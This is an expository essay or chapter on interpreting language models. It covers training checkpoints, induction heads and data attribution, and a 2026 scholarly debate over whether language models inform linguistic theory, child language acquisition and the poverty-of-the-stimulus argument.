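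Studying the final weights can also reveal strategies that nobody would have predicted from the training recipe. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that learned to judge depth from pairs of images, as people do with two eyes. It had to match each point in one image to the same point in the other. Gonçalves and Welchman traced the trained weights and found that the network worked mainly by suppressing false matches rather than detecting true ones.

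Simon and colleagues hope for a mathematical theory of training but expect that it alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They compare it to physics, and interpretability to biology. Biderman and colleagues also accept that a training recipe can reliably produce a property without anyone understanding why.

Outsiders often can't study a model's training history. Saphra says that even companies that provide some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints. For most commercial models, outside researchers have neither the checkpoints nor the weights.

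### Four questions about "lie"

The two approaches conflict less once the questions are separated.

| Question | Most direct evidence |
| --- | --- |
| How does this model choose "lie"? | Interventions on the finished model |
| Why does it have this mechanism and not another? | Training runs that differ in one respect |
| Will it handle a new construction? | A test, or a known mechanism where no test is possible |
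| What would change with different data? | Retraining on altered text |

Training history can suggest where to look when explaining why a particular model chooses "lie", such as attention heads that changed as accuracy rose. But it can also mislead. The heads that controlled agreement changed during Pythia-1B's training, so an accurate explanation of an early checkpoint would be wrong for the finished model.

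Researchers can't tell from the final weights why the model has this mechanism, because the weights contain no record of what else could have developed. They can look for alternatives by restarting training several times from the same checkpoint, changing only the order of the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments in which restarts from early checkpoints could end in quite different solutions. Restarts from later checkpoints tended to end in solutions so similar that researchers could blend their weights with almost no increase in loss. This method could show when a model settled on one rule for forming questions. Researchers would still have to examine the rules themselves, since models whose weights blend well may use different mechanisms.

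Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences such as "Aunt Sally", show how evidence from training and evidence from the finished model can work together. Switching the heads off in a finished model shows only that it relies on them now. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form. Normally, one layer has to record which token came before each position for a head in a later layer to use. The new design built that step into attention. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. This is strong evidence that forming the heads produced the ability, but the researchers had to know how the heads worked to design the experiment.

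The best way to find out whether a model can handle a new construction is usually to test it. Researchers can't test every sentence, but they can use a known mechanism to predict failures. Gao and colleagues used one to correctly predict that their model would close too few brackets in very long lists. When the mechanism is unknown, researchers can look for internal signs of the rule a model follows. Li and colleagues used attention heads for this, but predictions from those heads were often wrong.

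Questions about different data call for retraining, which is rarely affordable for a large model. Data attribution offers a cheaper estimate of how much a training sentence affected a prediction. One method, TracIn, computes

influence = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × (slopes for the training sentence · slopes for the test sentence)

The slopes show how the loss on each sentence would change with each weight. In a model with two weights, if the slopes are (2, −1) for one sentence and (1, −3) for the other, multiplying the matching slopes and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−3) = 5. The positive result means that learning to predict the training sentence also made the model better at predicting the test sentence. A researcher could use this calculation to find the training sentences that most increased the probability of "lie" after "The keys to the cabinet".

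The calculation treats the effect of each training step as linear and covers only the saved checkpoints. It also describes only the run that took place. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse this with what would happen if someone changed the data and trained again. A sentence might have had a large influence in one run even though, without it, the model would have learned the same thing from another sentence a few thousand steps later.

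## From an explained model to an explanation of human language

If researchers could follow every step from "The keys to the cabinet" to "lie" in one model and explain how training produced each step, they would understand a program. Linguists disagree sharply about whether the researchers would also know anything more about the people who say "lie".

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published many of the arguments together in 2026, as a long article with 25 short commentaries and a reply. In the article, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald argued that models can inform linguistic theory without replacing it. They finished their reply to the commentaries in April 2026.

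### Three levels of explanation

Several commentators rely on a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr held that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels:

| Level | Question | For "The keys to the cabinet lie there" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Choosing the verb form that matches the subject |
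| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | For example, marking "keys" as plural and copying the mark to the last word before the verb |
| Implementational | What carries out the steps physically? | Computer chips or a brain |

Probes, features and circuits mostly concern the algorithmic level. A person and a model that both choose "lie" are alike at the computational level but may use different algorithms.

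*Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) gives the example of the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One program for finding the tenth number keeps the latest two numbers and adds them, which takes eight additions. Another applies the definition literally, working out the ninth and eighth numbers separately, each from the beginning, which takes 54 additions. Both programs output 55, so it is impossible to tell from their answers which method they use, but it might be possible from their running times. Psycholinguists measure reading times for a similar reason.

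### Statistics and recursion

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models useless for linguistics. In their view, language is primarily a system in the mind for building structured thoughts. It puts units inside larger units recursively, without a fixed limit, as "the cabinet" sits inside "the keys to the cabinet". The structure determines the meaning, and speech only flattens it into a string of words. A language model analyses these strings and computes probabilities. They consider this an old idea, since the mathematician Andrei Markov published a statistical analysis of the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. If they are right, even a complete explanation of a language model would describe a different kind of system from human language.

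Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can learn from strings and still represent more than strings. People learn to speak from sound waves, but they don't represent language only as sound. Nor does using probabilities rule out recursion. For example, a small grammar could have these two rules:

- noun phrase → "the" + noun (probability 0.7)
- noun phrase → "the" + noun + "near" + noun phrase (probability 0.3)

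The second rule puts one noun phrase inside another, so the grammar can produce phrases of any length. With four equally likely nouns, "the keys near the cabinet" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.013. This grammar assigns probabilities to strings, as a language model does, and also gives each string a hierarchical structure.

The example counters the claim that a statistical system cannot be recursive, but it doesn't show that any actual language model is recursive. Interventions have shown that models use abstract properties such as grammatical number, and that they process different filler-gap constructions in partly the same way. This is evidence of structure, but not of a general recursive system that determines meaning.

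Capone and Lenci write that engineers could learn about aerodynamics from aeroplanes because aeroplanes really fly. But language connects forms with meanings, and they think models master only the forms, picking up meaning only as far as patterns of words reveal it. Futrell and Mahowald find it hard to believe that systems capable of long, coherent conversations don't understand language at all, though they acknowledge that this understanding may differ from a person's.

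Murphy and colleagues, in another commentary, say that models fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure. They cite their own experiments, in which they asked chatbots about sentences with invented words. One prompt defined "glart" as a group of alien creatures and also as the action of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who admit to picking an especially fanciful example, were not sure of the answer themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended. It added that the answer could change if the verb arranged its subject and object differently from "please".

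Even a wrong answer would not have shown much about how the model produces sentences. Lupyan (2025) notes in *Large language models have learned to use language* that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgements about grammar. Hanna and Mueller's results in Gemma support the same conclusion, since the features behind its answers to questions about a sentence barely overlapped with those it had used to predict the next word.

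### Sharks, dolphins and aliens

Resnik's objection applies even if models are good at language. He defines a scientific model as something whose parts and relationships correspond to those of the real system. Medical researchers choose an animal for each disease on this basis. They study tumours in mice because mice share cancer-related genetic pathways with people, and influenza in ferrets because their lungs are similar to ours. Nobody has shown comparable similarities between language models and people, so Resnik thinks it is premature to treat language models as a kind of laboratory animal.

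Futrell and Mahowald expect similarities between language models and humans. They argue that the harder a problem is, the fewer solutions it has, so two systems that solve it are likely to work alike. Resnik replies that language, unlike object recognition, consists of several very different problems, and that even a single problem can have more than one solution. For example, sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Resnik also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become brilliant conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He sees no reason to expect those brains to work like human ones.

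Futrell and Mahowald would want to study the aliens anyway. If scientists who study dolphins were given sharks whose brains were easy to examine, they could learn what catching prey requires and whether a more abstract description fits both animals. Futrell and Mahowald also think psycholinguists have exaggerated how separate the problems within language are, given that people seem to use sounds, syntax and meaning together when they process a sentence.

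This is a good defence of studying language models, but anyone who makes it accepts much of Resnik's point. The scientists would get ideas about dolphins from the sharks, but they would still have to test those ideas on dolphins. Resnik, too, accepts a supporting role for language models. Researchers can use them to estimate how predictable a word is for a reader, and a model can do this well without resembling the reader's brain. Nair and Phillips (2026) similarly argue in *Across the Levels of Analysis* that explaining how people predict words takes more than a machine's probabilities. A full explanation would identify the mental computation at each step.

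The philosopher Millière (2026) is more optimistic about the algorithmic level. He expects interpretability to reveal in unprecedented detail which algorithms statistical learners develop to solve linguistic tasks. His earlier chapter, *Language Models as Models of Language*, recommends controlling a model's training data and then intervening on its activations, so that the results can narrow down theories of how people acquire language. But even if interventions identify a model's algorithm, nobody has an equally detailed account of the human one to compare it with.

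### Piantadosi's claim

Noam Chomsky's generative linguistics holds that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. The main argument for it, called the poverty of the stimulus, is that the sentences a child hears fit many possible grammars, so the child could not settle on the right one without innate help. English question formation is a standard example, because most questions fit both a word-order rule and a structural rule.

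Steven Piantadosi has argued that language models refute this approach. His argument, as summarised in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026), is that models learn sophisticated grammar and meaning just by predicting words, without explicit rules or a universal grammar. Ambridge and Blything go further and treat the models themselves as better theories, because the models better predict which uses of a verb people find acceptable. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) calls the success of language models a large-scale confirmation of the linguist Mańczak's view that the frequency of words and phrases is the main organising principle of language.

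The best evidence for Piantadosi's side is a series of failed predictions. Futrell and Mahowald recall that Berwick and colleagues doubted in 2011 that recurrent networks could do much better than a model based on pairs of adjacent words. In 2015, Everaert and colleagues said that statistical methods without built-in structure could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" In 1979, Steven Pinker warned that a learner who relied on which words appear together would go badly wrong. After hearing "eat fish", "eat rabbits" and "must fish", such a learner would say "must rabbits".

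Ambridge, who studies how children learn language, would uninvent language models if he could, but he thinks they have changed his field. He calls them an existence proof that a learner can acquire a productive grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories. Brinkmann and colleagues found features for gender, number and tense that are shared across many languages, which suggests that models still end up with something like abstract categories, though in distributed form.

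Showing that a learner didn't need a theory's rules at the start also doesn't replace the theory. Heinz and Rawski complain that language models have revealed almost no new linguistic phenomena, and that tests of the models' grammar depend on phenomena linguists had already found. The sentence pairs in BLiMP are one such test.

### Generative grammar inside a neural network

McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, questions whether the success of language models counts against generative linguistics at all. A neural network can embody a generative theory. McCoy and his colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with a theory of syllables, using a technique called meta-learning:

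1. Generate many artificial languages that the theory allows.
2. Have the network learn one of them from a small number of examples.
3. Adjust the network's starting weights so that it would have learned that language faster.
4. Repeat with other languages, then test the network on a new one.

The resulting network learned a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. It could also handle longer words than any it had seen. It could learn languages that the theory rules out, but these took far more data, so the theory's distinction between possible and impossible languages became, in the network, a difference between easy and hard ones. McCoy points out that both descriptions can be true of the same network, one at Marr's computational level and the other at the algorithmic level.

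Ordinary language models might have acquired similar preferences without anyone intending it, either from their architecture or from training on computer code, which is full of nested structures. Bowers and Mitchell are less impressed by this line of research. They say the technique did not help language models learn much more efficiently when McCoy and Griffiths applied it to syntax in 2025.

Futrell and Mahowald agree that models may have learned what generative linguists describe, and say that finding it inside a model would be a striking victory for generative linguistics. Until then, they think the success of language models gives more support to usage-based linguistics, which holds that grammar emerges from patterns in the language people hear and use. Some usage-based linguists, including Bunzeck and colleagues, object that a usage-based theory is about people doing things with language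 in social situations, which a model trained on text doesn't experience.

Carefully restricted interventions could help settle part of this dispute by showing whether a model that chooses "lie" correctly has a hierarchical grammar or a large collection of special cases.

### How language could be learned

Suzuki and Sugawara think both Piantadosi and the critics ask too much of language models. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between how-possibly explanations, which show one way something could happen, and how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that actually produces it.

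Their example of the first kind is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own type. Even a mild preference, such as requiring a third of a counter's neighbours to be of its own type, was enough to segregate the grid. The model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't explain why any real city is segregated.

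A language model could do the same for claims about what learning requires. The poverty of the stimulus argument is that a certain kind of learning is impossible, so one believable counterexample would refute it, even if it came from a model that works nothing like a brain. Suzuki and Sugawara say that linguists who dismiss models for not working like people overlook this use. Those who want models to replace linguistic theory make the opposite mistake, because showing one possible way to learn language doesn't show that people learn it that way.

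Whether the counterexample is believable depends on background assumptions about language and the model, including what data the model learned from, what was built into it before training, and how much grammar it actually learned.

### Does a successful general learner rule out innate grammar?

The usual argument from models to people is that a general-purpose learner acquired English grammar, so people don't need an innate grammar to acquire it. This answers Chomsky only if the learner had no more evidence to learn from than a child does.

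Children learn their language from fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, according to Suzuki and Sugawara, and language models typically train on thousands to hundreds of thousands of times as much text. At 10 million words a year, a child would need about 100,000 years to hear a trillion words. A model's success after training on that much text therefore can't refute a claim about what can be learned from the amount of language a child hears.

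The BabyLM Challenge is a competition for models trained on a human-sized amount of text, at most 100 million words. Some entries performed about as well as Llama 2 on tests of grammar and understanding. But many of the best made hundreds or thousands of passes through their text, which a child can't do. Yang and colleagues' models, also trained on human-sized data, stayed close to chance on question formation, the construction at the centre of the argument. The evidence from human-sized data is therefore encouraging for grammar in general but weak for question formation.

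Bolhuis and colleagues also contrast the brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts that one data centre reportedly needs. Futrell and Mahowald reply that many of the models that linguists themselves train are tiny, and estimate that the electricity for one costs about 36 cents. Energy use is a poor argument in either case, because the poverty of the stimulus concerns the information available to a learner, not the power it uses.

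The learner's inductive biases are the next difficulty. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that the biases needed for language can be softer than generative linguists assumed and need not be specific to language, but they don't claim that language models disprove innate biases.

A small calculation shows what "soft" means. Suppose a learner starts out considering a structural rule 1,000 times as likely as a word-order rule, and then hears sentences that are each twice as probable under the word-order rule. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the structural rule are

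odds = 1,000 / 2ⁿ

After ten sentences the odds are 1,000/1,024, so the learner slightly prefers the word-order rule. A hard constraint would give the word-order rule a starting probability of zero, and no number of sentences could change that. McCoy's network eventually learned the languages that the theory excludes, so its bias was soft. Heinz and Rawski object that even apparently soft biases depend on hard limits in a network's design, so calling them general-purpose hides assumptions about the task. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every possible learner has such limits, and that in large networks these limits affect what the network learns less than the soft preferences do.

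People's biases may be soft as well. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for its brain scans, which showed a different response to the impossible rules.

Linguists can test learning biases by building them into models. In *A promise of LLMs*, Wilcox and Newport suggest adding constraints to a model's architecture or training objective, separately or together, and observing what each one changes. If a model trained on a human-sized amount of data learned the structural rule for questions only when it had a given constraint, that would be some evidence that the constraint was needed, at least for that kind of learner.

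### How much grammar did the model learn?

A language model can serve as a counterexample only if it has also learned the grammar in question. Lidz and Howitt doubt that language models have learned it, and they base their argument on islands, which are parts of a sentence that can't contain a gap. "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" is ungrammatical because the gap after "need" is inside the island "the claim that humans need". The same restriction rules out "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need", and it applies to several other constructions that look different. Linguists take this as a sign that people represent all these constructions in a common way.

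In 2024, Howitt and colleagues tested for such a common representation by training a language model on grammatical sentences like "It was syntax that the humans needed". After this training, the model respected islands in that construction but no longer respected them in sentences like "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need". This fits the uneven transfer that Boguraev and colleagues found in Pythia. Lidz and Howitt suspect that even the successful transfer came from constructions with similar wording. A larger model might do better, but it would also have been trained on more data, making it a weaker model of a child.

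A different problem appears in Icelandic, where an adjective before a noun, as in "a good doctor", has to match the gender of that noun even if the subject of the sentence has another gender. Ármannsson and colleagues report that native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The researchers also tested some of the strongest models available in 2024. The best was 57% accurate, and almost all the others did worse than chance. The models often matched the adjective to the subject instead, much as a model that ignored structure might match the verb to "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are here".

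Icelandic children seem to master this pattern from no more than 20 million words. The largest Icelandic text collection online has about 2.6 billion, or 130 times as many. The models had to rate sentences, which can understate what they have learned, and newer models may do better. But a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the failure, because the pattern is very common in Icelandic and the researchers found no exceptions to it when they searched that collection.

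A model that learns just one language without an innate grammar is enough to refute the claim that no human language can be learned without one. But children can learn any language, so a model that learns English well and Icelandic badly can't be a good account of how they do it. Futrell and Mahowald would expect Icelandic to be learnable too, perhaps with a different architecture, and say it would be very informative if it were not.

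### What people need and what they have

Even a model that learned English from a child's input, with no linguistic bias, would show only that people could manage without an innate grammar, not that they lack one. Similarly, some birds learn their song from other birds while some develop theirs without hearing it, so the existence of birds that learn doesn't show that all birds do.

The order in which children learn parts of a language can give more direct evidence of how they learn. Lidz and Howitt report that infants recognise the local links between a verb and its subject or object by 15 or 16 months, a few months before they recognise filler-gap dependencies. Explicit learning models suggest that this is because a child must already expect "buy" to have an object in order to notice the gap in "what did she buy __?". Bolhuis and colleagues point out that children also go through stages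 of using structures that adults don't, and a theory of learning should explain those too.

The work on checkpoints shows that language models allow at least some of this kind of developmental analysis, although Lidz and Howitt say that the nature of the models rules it out. Researchers could use checkpoints to test whether a model learns which verbs take objects before it learns filler-gap dependencies. Pythia-1B needed 4 billion tokens, or roughly 400 years of listening, to learn agreement across distracting clauses, so the training text would have to be much closer to a child's input for the comparison to mean much.

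A model and a child can learn parts of a language in a similar order for different reasons. Bunzeck and colleagues describe a 2019 comparison between a computational model and children learning Finnish and Polish, which have different verb endings for "I", "you" and so on. The model and the children mostly learned the endings in the same order. But the children learned the "I" forms before the "you" forms, even though they heard the "you" forms much more often. The model followed the frequencies and learned "you" first. Bunzeck and colleagues take this exception to show that children learn language in order to act in the social world, where a child who wants something has a use for "I". Training on more text would not obviously give a model that motive.

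### From a mechanism in a model to a mechanism in people

The other common inference is that if researchers find a grammatical structure in a model's activations, people may have it too. Suzuki and Sugawara explain what would justify this inference, using two requirements that Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024. First, the model should receive the same kind of input as people, do the same task and reproduce their pattern of behaviour. Second, its internal states should match brain activity after a simple transformation of the kind researchers use to match one person's brain to another's.

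Some image-recognition networks come close to meeting both requirements. They make errors like those of people and other primates, and their early, middle and late layers predict activity in successive stages of the brain's visual system. This success makes Futrell and Mahowald hopeful about language.

Language models match human behaviour less well. Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 that the models' probabilities underestimate how much people struggle with garden-path sentences. Futrell and Mahowald report that, in a test of verb agreement, GPT-2 preferred the right verb in nearly all of a set of sentences on which people were about 85% accurate. A model that never made people's mistakes would be a poor guide to how people choose verbs.

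The evidence from brains is harder to interpret. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues found that transformers could predict a large part of the measurable brain response to sentences. But untrained transformers could also predict some of it, and Feghhi and colleagues later argued that simple properties such as sentence length and a word's position accounted for much of the result. Neuroscientists also disagree on the boundaries of the brain's main language areas, as Suzuki and Sugawara note, so there is no accepted sequence of stages to match against a model's layers. A good overall match could therefore have little to do with grammar.

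A specific mechanism gives researchers a more precise hypothesis to test in people. For example, Pythia-70m copies a plural signal from "lawyers" through the relative clause in "The lawyers that the minister". If people do the same, they should sometimes wrongly choose a plural verb for "minister". But this mistake would not be enough to identify the mechanism, because a speaker might instead reach the verb, search memory for its subject and retrieve "lawyers" by accident.

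The two explanations differ about what happens before the verb. The first predicts a plural signal in the brain throughout the relative clause, while the second predicts that "lawyers" becomes active again only when the verb is due. Researchers could in principle tell them apart by recording brain activity during "that the minister", if they could detect a signal for grammatical number at each word. They could remove the signal from Pythia-70m, but they have no equally precise way to remove it from a person's brain.
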